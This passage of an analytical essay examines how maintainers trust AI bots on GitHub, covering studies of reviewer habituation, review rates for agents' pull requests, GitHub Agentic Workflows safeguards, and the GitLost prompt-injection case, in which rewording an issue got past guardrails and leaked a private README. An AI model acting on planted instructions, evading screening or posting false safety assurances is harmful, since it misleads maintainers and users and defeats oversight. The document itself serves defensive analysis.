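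Some evidence also suggests that developers distrust AI-generated assurances. When Rahman and colleagues asked what makes AI-written pull requests harder to approve, 25 of the 158 people who found them harder mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." These respondents meant evidence that came with AI-written code, though, and might see an AI's opinion of someone else's code differently.

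### Distrusting the code but believing the verdict

Developers may distrust a bot's code while relying on its assessment of other people's code. The survey and the students in the patch experiment support the claim about code, and the interviews about coverage bots give some support to the claim about assessments. But these studies involved different people, kinds of bot and years, and no study discussed here had the same developers judge the same bot in both roles.

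The evidence is mixed. People thought less of the Stack Overflow bot's answers when they knew a bot had written them, and those answers are closer to a triage bot's replies than pull requests are. But the students who worked with the tidying bot and the engineers at Microsoft showed no clear prejudice against automated or AI-assisted code.

The inference could still be right, because the two roles create different incentives. A maintainer who doubts a bot's pull request can close it and lose very little, but one who doubts a bot's review has to do the review personally, so believing the bot saves time. That would make people more accepting of a bot's reviews than of its code, even if they considered it equally competent at both. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

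Most of these studies also compare AI with a human developer, who in the survey might be a colleague with a long record in the project. An attacker, however, has to choose between speaking through the project's bot and speaking as a stranger with no record. Suppose a developer believes a colleague 60% of the time, the bot 30% and a stranger 5%. This developer would appear to distrust bots in a study that compared the bot with the colleague, but would believe the bot six times as often as the stranger.

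A useful experiment would show developers the same false claim about a file from a new account, the project's bot and a maintainer, and record who installs the file or merges the change. Repeating it with the bot as the author of the code would test whether the bot's role matters. Until someone does this, developers' general attitude towards bots is a poor guide to the value of b.

### Why a good record protects little

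Developers might sensibly judge a particular bot by how often it has been right, rather than by what people think of bots in general. The students in the tidying-bot study said they did something like this with one another, reviewing more closely when a contributor's earlier work had been poor. They saw one danger in judging the bot this way, which was that after proposing simple changes for long enough, it might propose a risky one that nobody examined properly.

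An attacker creates the same danger deliberately. Suppose a triage bot has handled 1,000 issues, of which 990 were ordinary and 10 were hostile. It was right about 98% of the ordinary issues and 50% of the hostile ones. Its overall score is

(990 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.50) ÷ 1,000 = 97.5%.

A maintainer who sees that score might reasonably trust the bot, but a reader who opens a hostile issue has only a 50% chance of getting a correct answer.

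The bot's score would hardly change if it were much better or much worse at resisting attacks. It would have scored 98.0% if it had been right about all 10 hostile issues, and 97.0% if it had been wrong about all of them. A slightly harder batch of ordinary bug reports could just as easily change the score by one percentage point.

Checking a sample of the bot's work wouldn't help much. If the maintainer picked 100 of the 1,000 issues at random and examined each answer carefully, there would be about a 35% chance that the sample contained no hostile issues. A typical sample would contain one, which is too few to estimate how the bot handles attacks.

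A reader can better judge whether to trust a bot by considering how often it has been right about similar issues. Suppose all 10 hostile issues linked to a program on an outside site, but only 20 of the ordinary ones did. If the bot was still right about 98% of those 20, it was right about 82% of the 30 issues with such links, which is much less reassuring than its overall score. But readers can rarely look up a bot's overall score, let alone its score on one kind of issue.

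Even a separate score for hostile issues describes only past attacks. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, each attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. If the triage bot behaves similarly, its 50% score on hostile issues could come from five attacks that nearly always work and five that rarely do. An attacker who finds one that works can keep using it, and the bot might then get all of the next 10 hostile issues wrong. With the same number of ordinary issues as before, its overall score would be 97.0%.

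## How closely people check agents' work over time

A false verdict from a bot would do less harm if people routinely checked what bots produce. Most practitioners in the survey on AI-written code said they start with less trust in it, but their behaviour may not match what they say, and may change as they get used to an agent. GitHub records who reviewed each pull request, when, and what they decided, so researchers can study this behaviour directly.

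Nearly all of this research is about code that agents write, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether people would catch a false "confirmed safe" or a wrong label. A maintainer who has stopped reading an agent's code closely might also stop questioning its comments, but nobody seems to have tested this by following the same people.

### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Their 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

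The team compared each person's later reviews with that person's own earlier ones. Comparing all the reviews from January with all those from July could have misled them. If strict reviewers had left and lenient ones had stayed, the approval rate would have risen even though nobody had changed how they reviewed.

| | Earliest tenth of each person's reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the pull request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
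| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the start of the period to the end, and line comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of reviewers approved more often and 28% approved less often.

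The median delay before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it includes all the time when nobody was looking at it. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading. The data don't show reading time, so the longer delay is poor evidence that reviewers read either more or less carefully.

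To check whether reviewers had become more lenient overall, the team collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise in approvals of agents' work. This comparison used monthly averages, though, because too few reviewers had enough data to track individually.

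### Carelessness or better code

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during 2025.

The team fitted a statistical model to each reviewer to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so I would not expect such a model to separate the two effects well.

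Results for individual agents are also mixed. Approval of Copilot's work rose by 9.1 points, while the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. Copilot could have improved, but people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. This suggests that the reviewers themselves changed, although these groups were also small.

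Better agents could also raise the approval rate because it counts reviews, not pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request before approving it, one review in three is an approval. If a better agent needs only one round of comments, the figure becomes one in two, even though the reviewer has been just as careful and has accepted the same pull request. The data are consistent with this. Reviews that neither approved nor requested changes fell from about 61% to 52% of the total, which accounts for roughly nine points of the 14.5-point rise in the approval rate.

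People may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but size is not a reliable measure of difficulty. Better-chosen tasks could even explain the comparison with human-written code, since the two approval rates will move apart if agents take over the easy work and leave people with the harder work.

The main argument for habituation is that comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer line comments per review, while those with stable approval rates commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues reason that people with justified confidence would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. However, comments mostly show what reviewers chose to raise, and someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave none. Better code would therefore also produce more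 approvals and fewer comments.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), analysed 10,104 line comments from the same group of reviewers. Reviewers apparently commented less often but in much the same way. The average length barely changed (17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end), and the comments did not become significantly less technical or less likely to ask for something specific. This makes the case for carelessness look weaker, because tired or inattentive reviewers might be expected to write shorter and vaguer comments.

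The topics of each person's comments shifted over time, which might only mean that they were reviewing different parts of a project. A program that used this shift to guess whether comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, while always guessing "later" scored 0.71. A project probably couldn't rely on the wording of reviews to tell when reviewers had stopped paying attention.

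Even reviewers who are right to trust an agent more may miss a rare bad change, as the students who worked with the tidying bot feared. Neither study measured that risk, which would require planting known flaws early and late in a reviewer's experience and counting how many the reviewer caught.

### Pull requests with no visible human review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. Of those that were reviewed, 58.8% had reviews only from other agents. The table gives each outcome as a share of all pull requests and adds a comparison within projects that had both human and agent authors.

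| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews only from agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as other people's work. The low figure of 15.9% may therefore reflect the projects where agents do most of the work more than how reviewers treat an agent's code. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests.

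Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read it and silently approved it. People therefore checked more than the table shows, though how much more is unknown. But outsiders can't see silent checks either. In the shared projects, an agent's review was the only visible assessment of more than a third of pull requests, including those that people wrote, so anyone who wanted a second opinion on a misleading bot review there would have found none.

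People may also review agents' work more often now than when these data were collected. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the steady rate for people's work. This encouraging trend doesn't fit the idea that oversight weakens as people get used to agents.

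Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only reviewer. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Counting the developer as the author seems better for catching misleading messages, since a developer who asked for a change has a reason to want it merged.

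This finding doesn't directly contradict *Habituation at the Gate*, because more pull requests could get a human review even as each experienced reviewer becomes quicker to approve.

### When only bots comment

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, presented by Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues in April 2026, examined agents' pull requests that had review comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. It found that those with comments only from bots did not go through easily, which suggests that maintainers don't simply follow review bots.

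| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The difference doesn't show that bot reviews make a merge less likely. People may comment on the changes they care about and leave the rest to the bots, in which case the bot-only pull requests would have had a lower merge rate anyway. The merge rate also can't show whether maintainers believed the bots, because the study didn't separate favourable reviews from critical ones. Maintainers still merged 127 of the pull requests that only bots had commented on, though some presumably checked the code without commenting.

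Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that unhelpful comments were part of the problem. They examined the 98 bot-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging, and counted comments as useful if they addressed matters such as crashes, security or poor design. In 60.2% of the 98, no more than 30% of the comments were useful. They conclude that unhelpful comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but they didn't rate the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been just as unhelpful.

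### Review in AI research projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) gives more recent data from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, even if that was only an approval without comment. This is probably one reason why its review rates are much higher than those of Duma and colleagues.

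| Merged pull requests, June 2026 | Reviewed by another person | Same, weighted by contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

Weighting projects by the number of regular contributors instead of the number of pull requests removes the gap between the first two rows. The gap therefore seems to come from projects where relatively few people produce many pull requests. Some of the work in the first row must also have involved AI, because many tools leave no trace.

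The 42 high-volume accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, are a greater concern. Bodkin and colleagues defined them by volume alone, so they may not all use AI. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Even if people review everyone else's work as often as before, more code is now merged without a second person looking at it.

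For work with no detected AI use, human comments per 1,000 lines of code fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues take falling rates like this to suggest reduced attention, but much of the fall reflects larger pull requests. Their monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 to 600 lines, while the number of human comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1. Reviewed pull requests with detected AI use also averaged about 1.1 human comments in June 2026.

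### Longer discussions of agents' code

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which seems to suggest closer checking.

The figure comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, in which Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 discussions attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. They counted the comments in each discussion started by a person. Discussions of human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase is about one extra comment in every five discussions.

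Some of the extra comments came from the agents, which often reply when a person comments on their code. In one discussion with 16 turns, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so first. The reviewer was paying attention, but spent much of the effort managing the agent.

The count also leaves out every pull request on which nobody started a discussion. If people started half as many discussions on agents' code as on human-written code, and each one was 11.8% longer, the total number of comments would still be 44% lower. Discussions can therefore be longer even if many pull requests go unreviewed or reviewers approve more readily as they gain experience.

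### How people respond to a bot's review

Zhong and colleagues also studied agents' comments, which are closer to the problem of misleading bot messages, and found that developers don't accept everything a bot proposes. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code replacements that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of suggestions from people. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a response, 28.7% were wrong and another 16.4% were unnecessary.

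Developers may not reject a false all-clear as readily as they reject a suggestion. A developer who tries out a suggestion may find that it breaks the code, but an all-clear requires no action, so a busy maintainer can accept it without testing it. About 85% of the discussions that AI reviewers started on human-written code ended after the bot's first comment, and the record doesn't show whether developers ignored those comments or quietly agreed with them.

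Maintainers could also read too much into what a bot doesn't mention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 reviews from one AI system with reviews by people. Security was the subject of 19.1% of the human reviews but only 2.0% of the AI reviews, which dealt much more with coding conventions. Engineers acted on the AI's security comments about as often as on those from people, so the shortage of such comments mattered more than any distrust of them. But Zhong and colleagues found that 99% of comments from Cursor's reviewer were about defects, so products differ. A maintainer who sees several style comments and no security warning would need to know which kind of reviewer wrote them before feeling reassured by the lack of a warning.

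## How platforms limit what a bot's word can do

Maintainers may not look closely at what a bot produces, so platforms also limit what it can publish and what its messages can trigger. GitHub documents such limits in detail for Agentic Workflows, where maintainers describe a task in plain English and an AI agent carries it out in an ordinary workflow. SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* dates the first version to February 2026. A public preview opened in June (GitHub, 2026), and *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the full release followed on 28 October for free and paid plans.

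### From a stranger's issue to a published comment

If the project with the video converter had used this system, an initial stage would have checked whether the stranger who opened the issue was allowed to start the workflow, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. That stage also cleans up the issue's text. Among other things, it replaces links to sites that the maintainers haven't approved with "(redacted)".

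The agent then runs in a job that can read the project but can't change it, behind a firewall that limits which sites it can reach. To reply, it files a request containing the proposed comment instead of posting it directly. When the agent has finished, another job uses AI to screen the request for signs of an attack. If the request passes, a job with permission to write to issues applies the maintainers' limits, cleans the text again and publishes the comment.

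A stranger who takes complete control of the agent can therefore only submit requests. But a false "confirmed safe" is an ordinary comment, which the workflow is designed to publish, and no stage checks the claim against evidence. The firewall would probably also have kept the agent from downloading the stranger's file, so the agent couldn't have examined the file before calling it safe.

### What maintainers can restrict

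The table gives some of the limits in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the documentation for the publishing stage.

| Request | Default limit | Stricter option | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | One per run, on the item that started it | Only on items with a label the maintainers choose | The comment is false |
| Labels | Five requests per run, using labels that already exist | Lists of allowed and blocked labels | The agent picks the wrong allowed label |
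| Links in a comment | 50, to approved sites only | A lower maximum | A malicious file is on an approved site |
| Pull request review | One per run, with any verdict | Comments only, with no approvals | The review misses a flaw |

The label lists check the agent's answer before it takes effect, which the openai/codex labeller's second job did not do. GitHub suggests blocking labels that start other workflows. The publishing job also strips HTML comments from the agent's text, so a hijacked agent can't use them to leave hidden notes for other agents.

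The link filter would offer only limited protection. It would remove the stranger's link from the bot's reply, but the bot could still vouch for "the file linked above". The filter would also let the link through if the stranger put the file on GitHub, because GitHub's own addresses are always on the approved list.

Maintainers can go further and require a person to approve the publishing job before it runs. They could also limit the agent to prewritten replies, none of which calls a file safe. That would prevent a stranger from persuading the agent to call a file safe, though the agent could still choose the wrong reply.

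However, prewritten replies would need a custom job. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the standard protections don't cover custom jobs or agents with direct write permission. Someone who knows only that a project uses Agentic Workflows can't tell which limits apply to its bot.

### What the screening looks for

GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the screening model checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any of these, the workflow fails and publishes nothing. The workflow also stops if the screening breaks down.

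The false reply could pass all three checks. If made-up test results had misled the agent, its reply would contain no secret or code, and there would have been no planted instruction to find. The screening model receives the agent's requests and the workflow's prompt, but it has no access to the project's current state. By default it also uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may share weaknesses.

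Maintainers can choose a different engine, add instructions or run ordinary security scanners at this stage. Better instructions may matter more than a different model, as they did when Gong and colleagues retested the code changes that had fooled Sonnet 5. Maintainers worried about false assurances could instruct the screening model to block any claim that a file is safe unless it includes a scan result. GitHub's documentation gives no catch rate for the default screening, and a custom rule would need its own tests.

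### Whose text the agent may read

GitHub can also filter what reaches the agent. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a system that rates each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code gets the highest rating, followed by "approved" for content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" for content from other contributors, and "none" for content from people with no history in the project. Maintainers set a minimum rating, and the filter removes everything below it. They can raise a single issue to "approved" with a label or, if they turn the option on, a thumbs-up.

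This suits an agent that needs only trusted material, but a triage agent has to read reports from outsiders. GitHub Next suggests a minimum of "unapproved" for triage, which would have hidden the stranger's issue along with any honest user's first bug report. The filter can also hide warnings. Demir was apparently new to myNetwork, so an agent summarising that discussion might have left out the warning that the code was malicious. It would presumably have left out Brandt's endorsement too.

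The filter draws on an established theory called decentralized information flow control, in which data carries labels for how trustworthy and how secret it is. Under that theory, a program that accepts less trustworthy data can't write to a place that requires more trustworthy data. Applied to bots, this suggests a simple rule:

rating of a bot's comment = lowest rating of any text the agent was allowed to read.

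GitHub's list of trusted bots can break this rule, because the filter rates everything from a listed bot as "approved". If a listed bot reads strangers' issues, its summary of a stranger's claim gets a higher rating than the claim. A second agent could then accept the summary even though the filter had hidden the original. Maintainers can prevent this trust laundering by keeping any bot that reads strangers' text off the list. The built-in list includes Copilot and Dependabot, the bot that BoostSecurity turned into a confused deputy.

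### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack that got an agent in this system to reveal private information. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other projects, including private ones.

Levi opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and contained instructions for the agent. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent copied a private project's README (its introductory file) into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got past them.

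The demonstration used Noma's own test projects, and Noma published it with GitHub's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added a warning about sharing keys between projects that Noma proposed for GitHub's documentation.

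The separation between the agent and the publishing job worked. The agent had no write permission, and the comment appeared where the workflow allowed comments. The guardrail failed, and so did the configuration, which gave private data to an agent that read text from the public. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* also attributes the leak to this combination. The configuration seems the more serious failure, since an attacker who can keep rewording a request needs the guardrail to fail only once. Limiting the agent to one public project would have left it with nothing private to reveal.

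The same theory has a rule for secrecy, under which an agent that has read private data can't write to a public page, whatever an attacker persuades it to do. The Next Web is therefore too pessimistic when it says the flaw has no code fix. GitHub Next says its system already tracks the information this rule needs but doesn't yet block leaks.

Like "Comment and Control", GitLost did its damage whether or not anyone believed the comment. Neither of these fixes would stop a bot from posting a false "confirmed safe" message, because doing so requires no private data.

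### When advice becomes authorisation

A bot's comment that code looks fine is advice that a maintainer can ignore, but its approval authorises a change if the project's rules allow the change to merge because of that approval.

In 2025 GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, could leave only comments, which did not count towards a project's required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review*, an announcement from autumn 2026, says Copilot now "can approve your pull request when it's ready to merge". It is unclear from that wording whether Copilot's approval counts towards the required approvals. Maintainers can find out by requiring one approval in a test project and checking whether GitHub allows a merge with only Copilot's.

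A review agent in Agentic Workflows can also submit approvals unless maintainers restrict it. GitHub recommends limiting the agent to comments because a bot's objection can leave a pull request blocked. Preventing false approvals is at least as good a reason for this limit.

Three optional features can give an agent's opinion more force than a maintainer might expect:

- An agent can post a pass or fail result among a project's automated checks. If the project requires that check before merging, the agent's "pass" is part of the authorisation.
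- A clean review can dismiss the same bot's earlier objection, even if the new review is only a comment. Someone who persuades the bot on a second attempt would remove the block from the first.
- An agent can approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission. That wait was one of the two safeguards in the myNetwork case.

### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation" as ASI09 in its list for AI agents. *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, defines it as the risks that arise when people trust an agent too much or wrongly and that trust is abused, intentionally or not. An attacker can do this without taking over the agent, through a support ticket or document that the agent turns into a convincing recommendation.

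ASI09 fits the false "confirmed safe" well. It is broader than trust laundering because it includes agents that mislead people by accident. But it covers only human trust, so it leaves out software that trusts a bot's name, as Claude Code Action did. An incident may need more than one category. If the stranger had planted an instruction, prompt injection would explain how the claim got into the reply, and ASI09 why someone acted on it. A team that recorded only prompt injection might fix the prompt but still let the bot make safety claims.

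Snyk's main example is an invented security engineer who gradually stops checking an agent that is usually right. The audit log looks the same whether the engineer investigated a recommendation or just clicked "approve". Snyk suggests recording how long reviewers spend and whether they open the evidence. Those records would have helped Yu and colleagues distinguish careless review from better code. But reviewers may object to the monitoring, and they can open a page without reading it.

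Snyk argues that telling people to be more careful doesn't work, but also calls awareness of the problem one of the strongest defences. The phishing evidence fits the first claim better, because safety advice didn't stop repeated clicking in the study by Hydari and colleagues.

### Helping readers judge a message

Snyk recommends making evidence quick to open and avoiding words such as "safe" and "approved" that imply a guarantee. The table applies these and related ideas to the converter example. No published study seems to have tested any of them with people reading false bot comments.

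| Measure | What the bot or project could do | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show whose text prompted the message | Say that the reply relies on a report from a new account | Prominent "external" notices helped hospital staff avoid phishing |
| Mark quoted claims | Write "the reporter says the file is safe" | Separating unverified comments from code helped an AI reviewer |
| Link to evidence | Link to a scan of that exact file | No close test |
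| State what was not checked | Write "nobody has opened this file" | No close test |
| Use separate accounts | Keep the labelling bot from commenting on safety | No close test |

GitHub already gives readers some information about where a bot's comment came from. By default, comments from Agentic Workflows end with a footer that identifies them as generated and names the workflow. Maintainers can remove the footer or customise it to include a link to the run and the number of the issue that started the run. The footer's standard fields don't include whose text the agent read, although the filter that already rates authors could supply some of this information. GitHub also marks quoted claims in one case, when an agent fails and gives a reason. The failure report can include that reason with the label "unverified".

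*PerMIT* has a stronger version of source disclosure. Before untrusted text from an agent's memory can reach a sensitive tool, the system displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and someone has to approve the text. No attack succeeded in the main security test, but AI models made the approval decisions, so the result doesn't show how well people would do. Approval means only that the agent may use the text, not that the text is true. It also covers the same text in the same tool in every later task. A project that used this system for comments would need to limit each approval to one issue. Otherwise, an approved comment saying "this file is safe" might reappear under a different file.

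Linking to evidence is probably the most useful measure on the list, because readers can check the claim without guessing how reliable the bot is. But the evidence has to support the claim itself. A link to the workflow's log would show only that the bot ran, and many readers would take it as proof that the bot had scanned the file.

Separate accounts would help regular users avoid judging a bot's safety claims by its good record on labels. They would also let the filter trust an update bot without trusting the triage bot. They would help less with someone who arrives from a search engine and doesn't know what each bot is for.

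### Repairing a misleading post

If a false message gets through, the maintainers should first stop the bot from posting more. They can disable its workflow or switch it to GitHub's "staged" mode, which shows what the agent would have published without publishing it. They should also pause any scheduled script that acts on the bot's labels. Before changing the page, they should save the stranger's text and the run's records, because GitHub deletes stored output after a set period.

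Next, a maintainer should put a correction at the top of the comment, saying what was wrong, and remove the dangerous link from both the comment and the issue above it. Deleting the comment without explanation would give no warning to people who had already followed it. GitHub can collapse a comment and give a reason, but "false" is not one of the options. The default for automatic hiding, "outdated", would suggest that the file used to be safe.

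The same bot may have repeated the claim elsewhere. Agentic Workflows adds a hidden marker to what it publishes, so maintainers can search for everything from one workflow, though the search can miss posts from custom jobs that don't add the marker. If the agent keeps a memory between runs, maintainers should check that too, or the claim may come back.

Removing a wrong label doesn't undo what the label caused. GitHub's system has no general rollback, so maintainers have to trace the effects themselves. They need to reopen and unlock issues, return reports to the right team and check whether a "safe to test" label let a stranger's code run. If it did, they should replace any credentials the code could have reached and confirm that the old ones no longer work. Cline didn't confirm this, and a stolen token remained usable.

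Finally, the project has to reach people who received the original comment by email, because GitHub doesn't normally send another email when someone edits a comment. A maintainer should post a new comment that names the affected file and tells people what to do if they installed it. They should use their own account, since readers now have good reason to doubt the bot. If many people may have installed the file, the project should also publish a security advisory, because some of them won't be following the issue.

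### What the limits cost

Requiring a human to approve every comment would slow triage considerably. Of the 1,000 issues handled by the invented bot described earlier, 30 linked to a program on an outside site, including all 10 hostile ones. At two minutes per approval, checking every reply would take about 33 hours, while checking only the replies to those 30 would take one hour.

Maintainers might also review the smaller queue more carefully, because one reply in three would involve an attack. In the full queue, only one in 100 would, and a maintainer could easily get used to clicking "approve". But attackers could learn to avoid outside links, so the project would need to review its rule from time to time. The project would also do well to hold back any reply that calls a file or a change safe, whatever the issue links to.

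Filtering out newcomers takes maintainers almost no time, but it hurts honest newcomers. A review bot limited to a trusted list of contributors, like the one Isbarov and colleagues tested, can't help with the contributions that maintainers know least about. For triage, a project could let the agent apply labels from a short list to newcomers' issues but have a person write any reply. Newcomers would wait longer for an answer, but their reports would still reach the right team.

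Screening causes a similar problem when it blocks an honest reply, because the workflow fails and the reporter gets no reply. GitHub's advice on false alarms includes refining the instructions and temporarily disabling the check to test it, but a busy maintainer might forget to turn it back on.

Notices to readers are so easy to add that platforms may be tempted to put one on everything. The standard footer does little to help readers tell a false safety claim from a harmless explanation of a label, and regular users will probably stop noticing it. A notice that appears only when a bot makes a safety claim based on a stranger's text would be rarer and more useful. To show it reliably, the platform would have to track where the claim came from.
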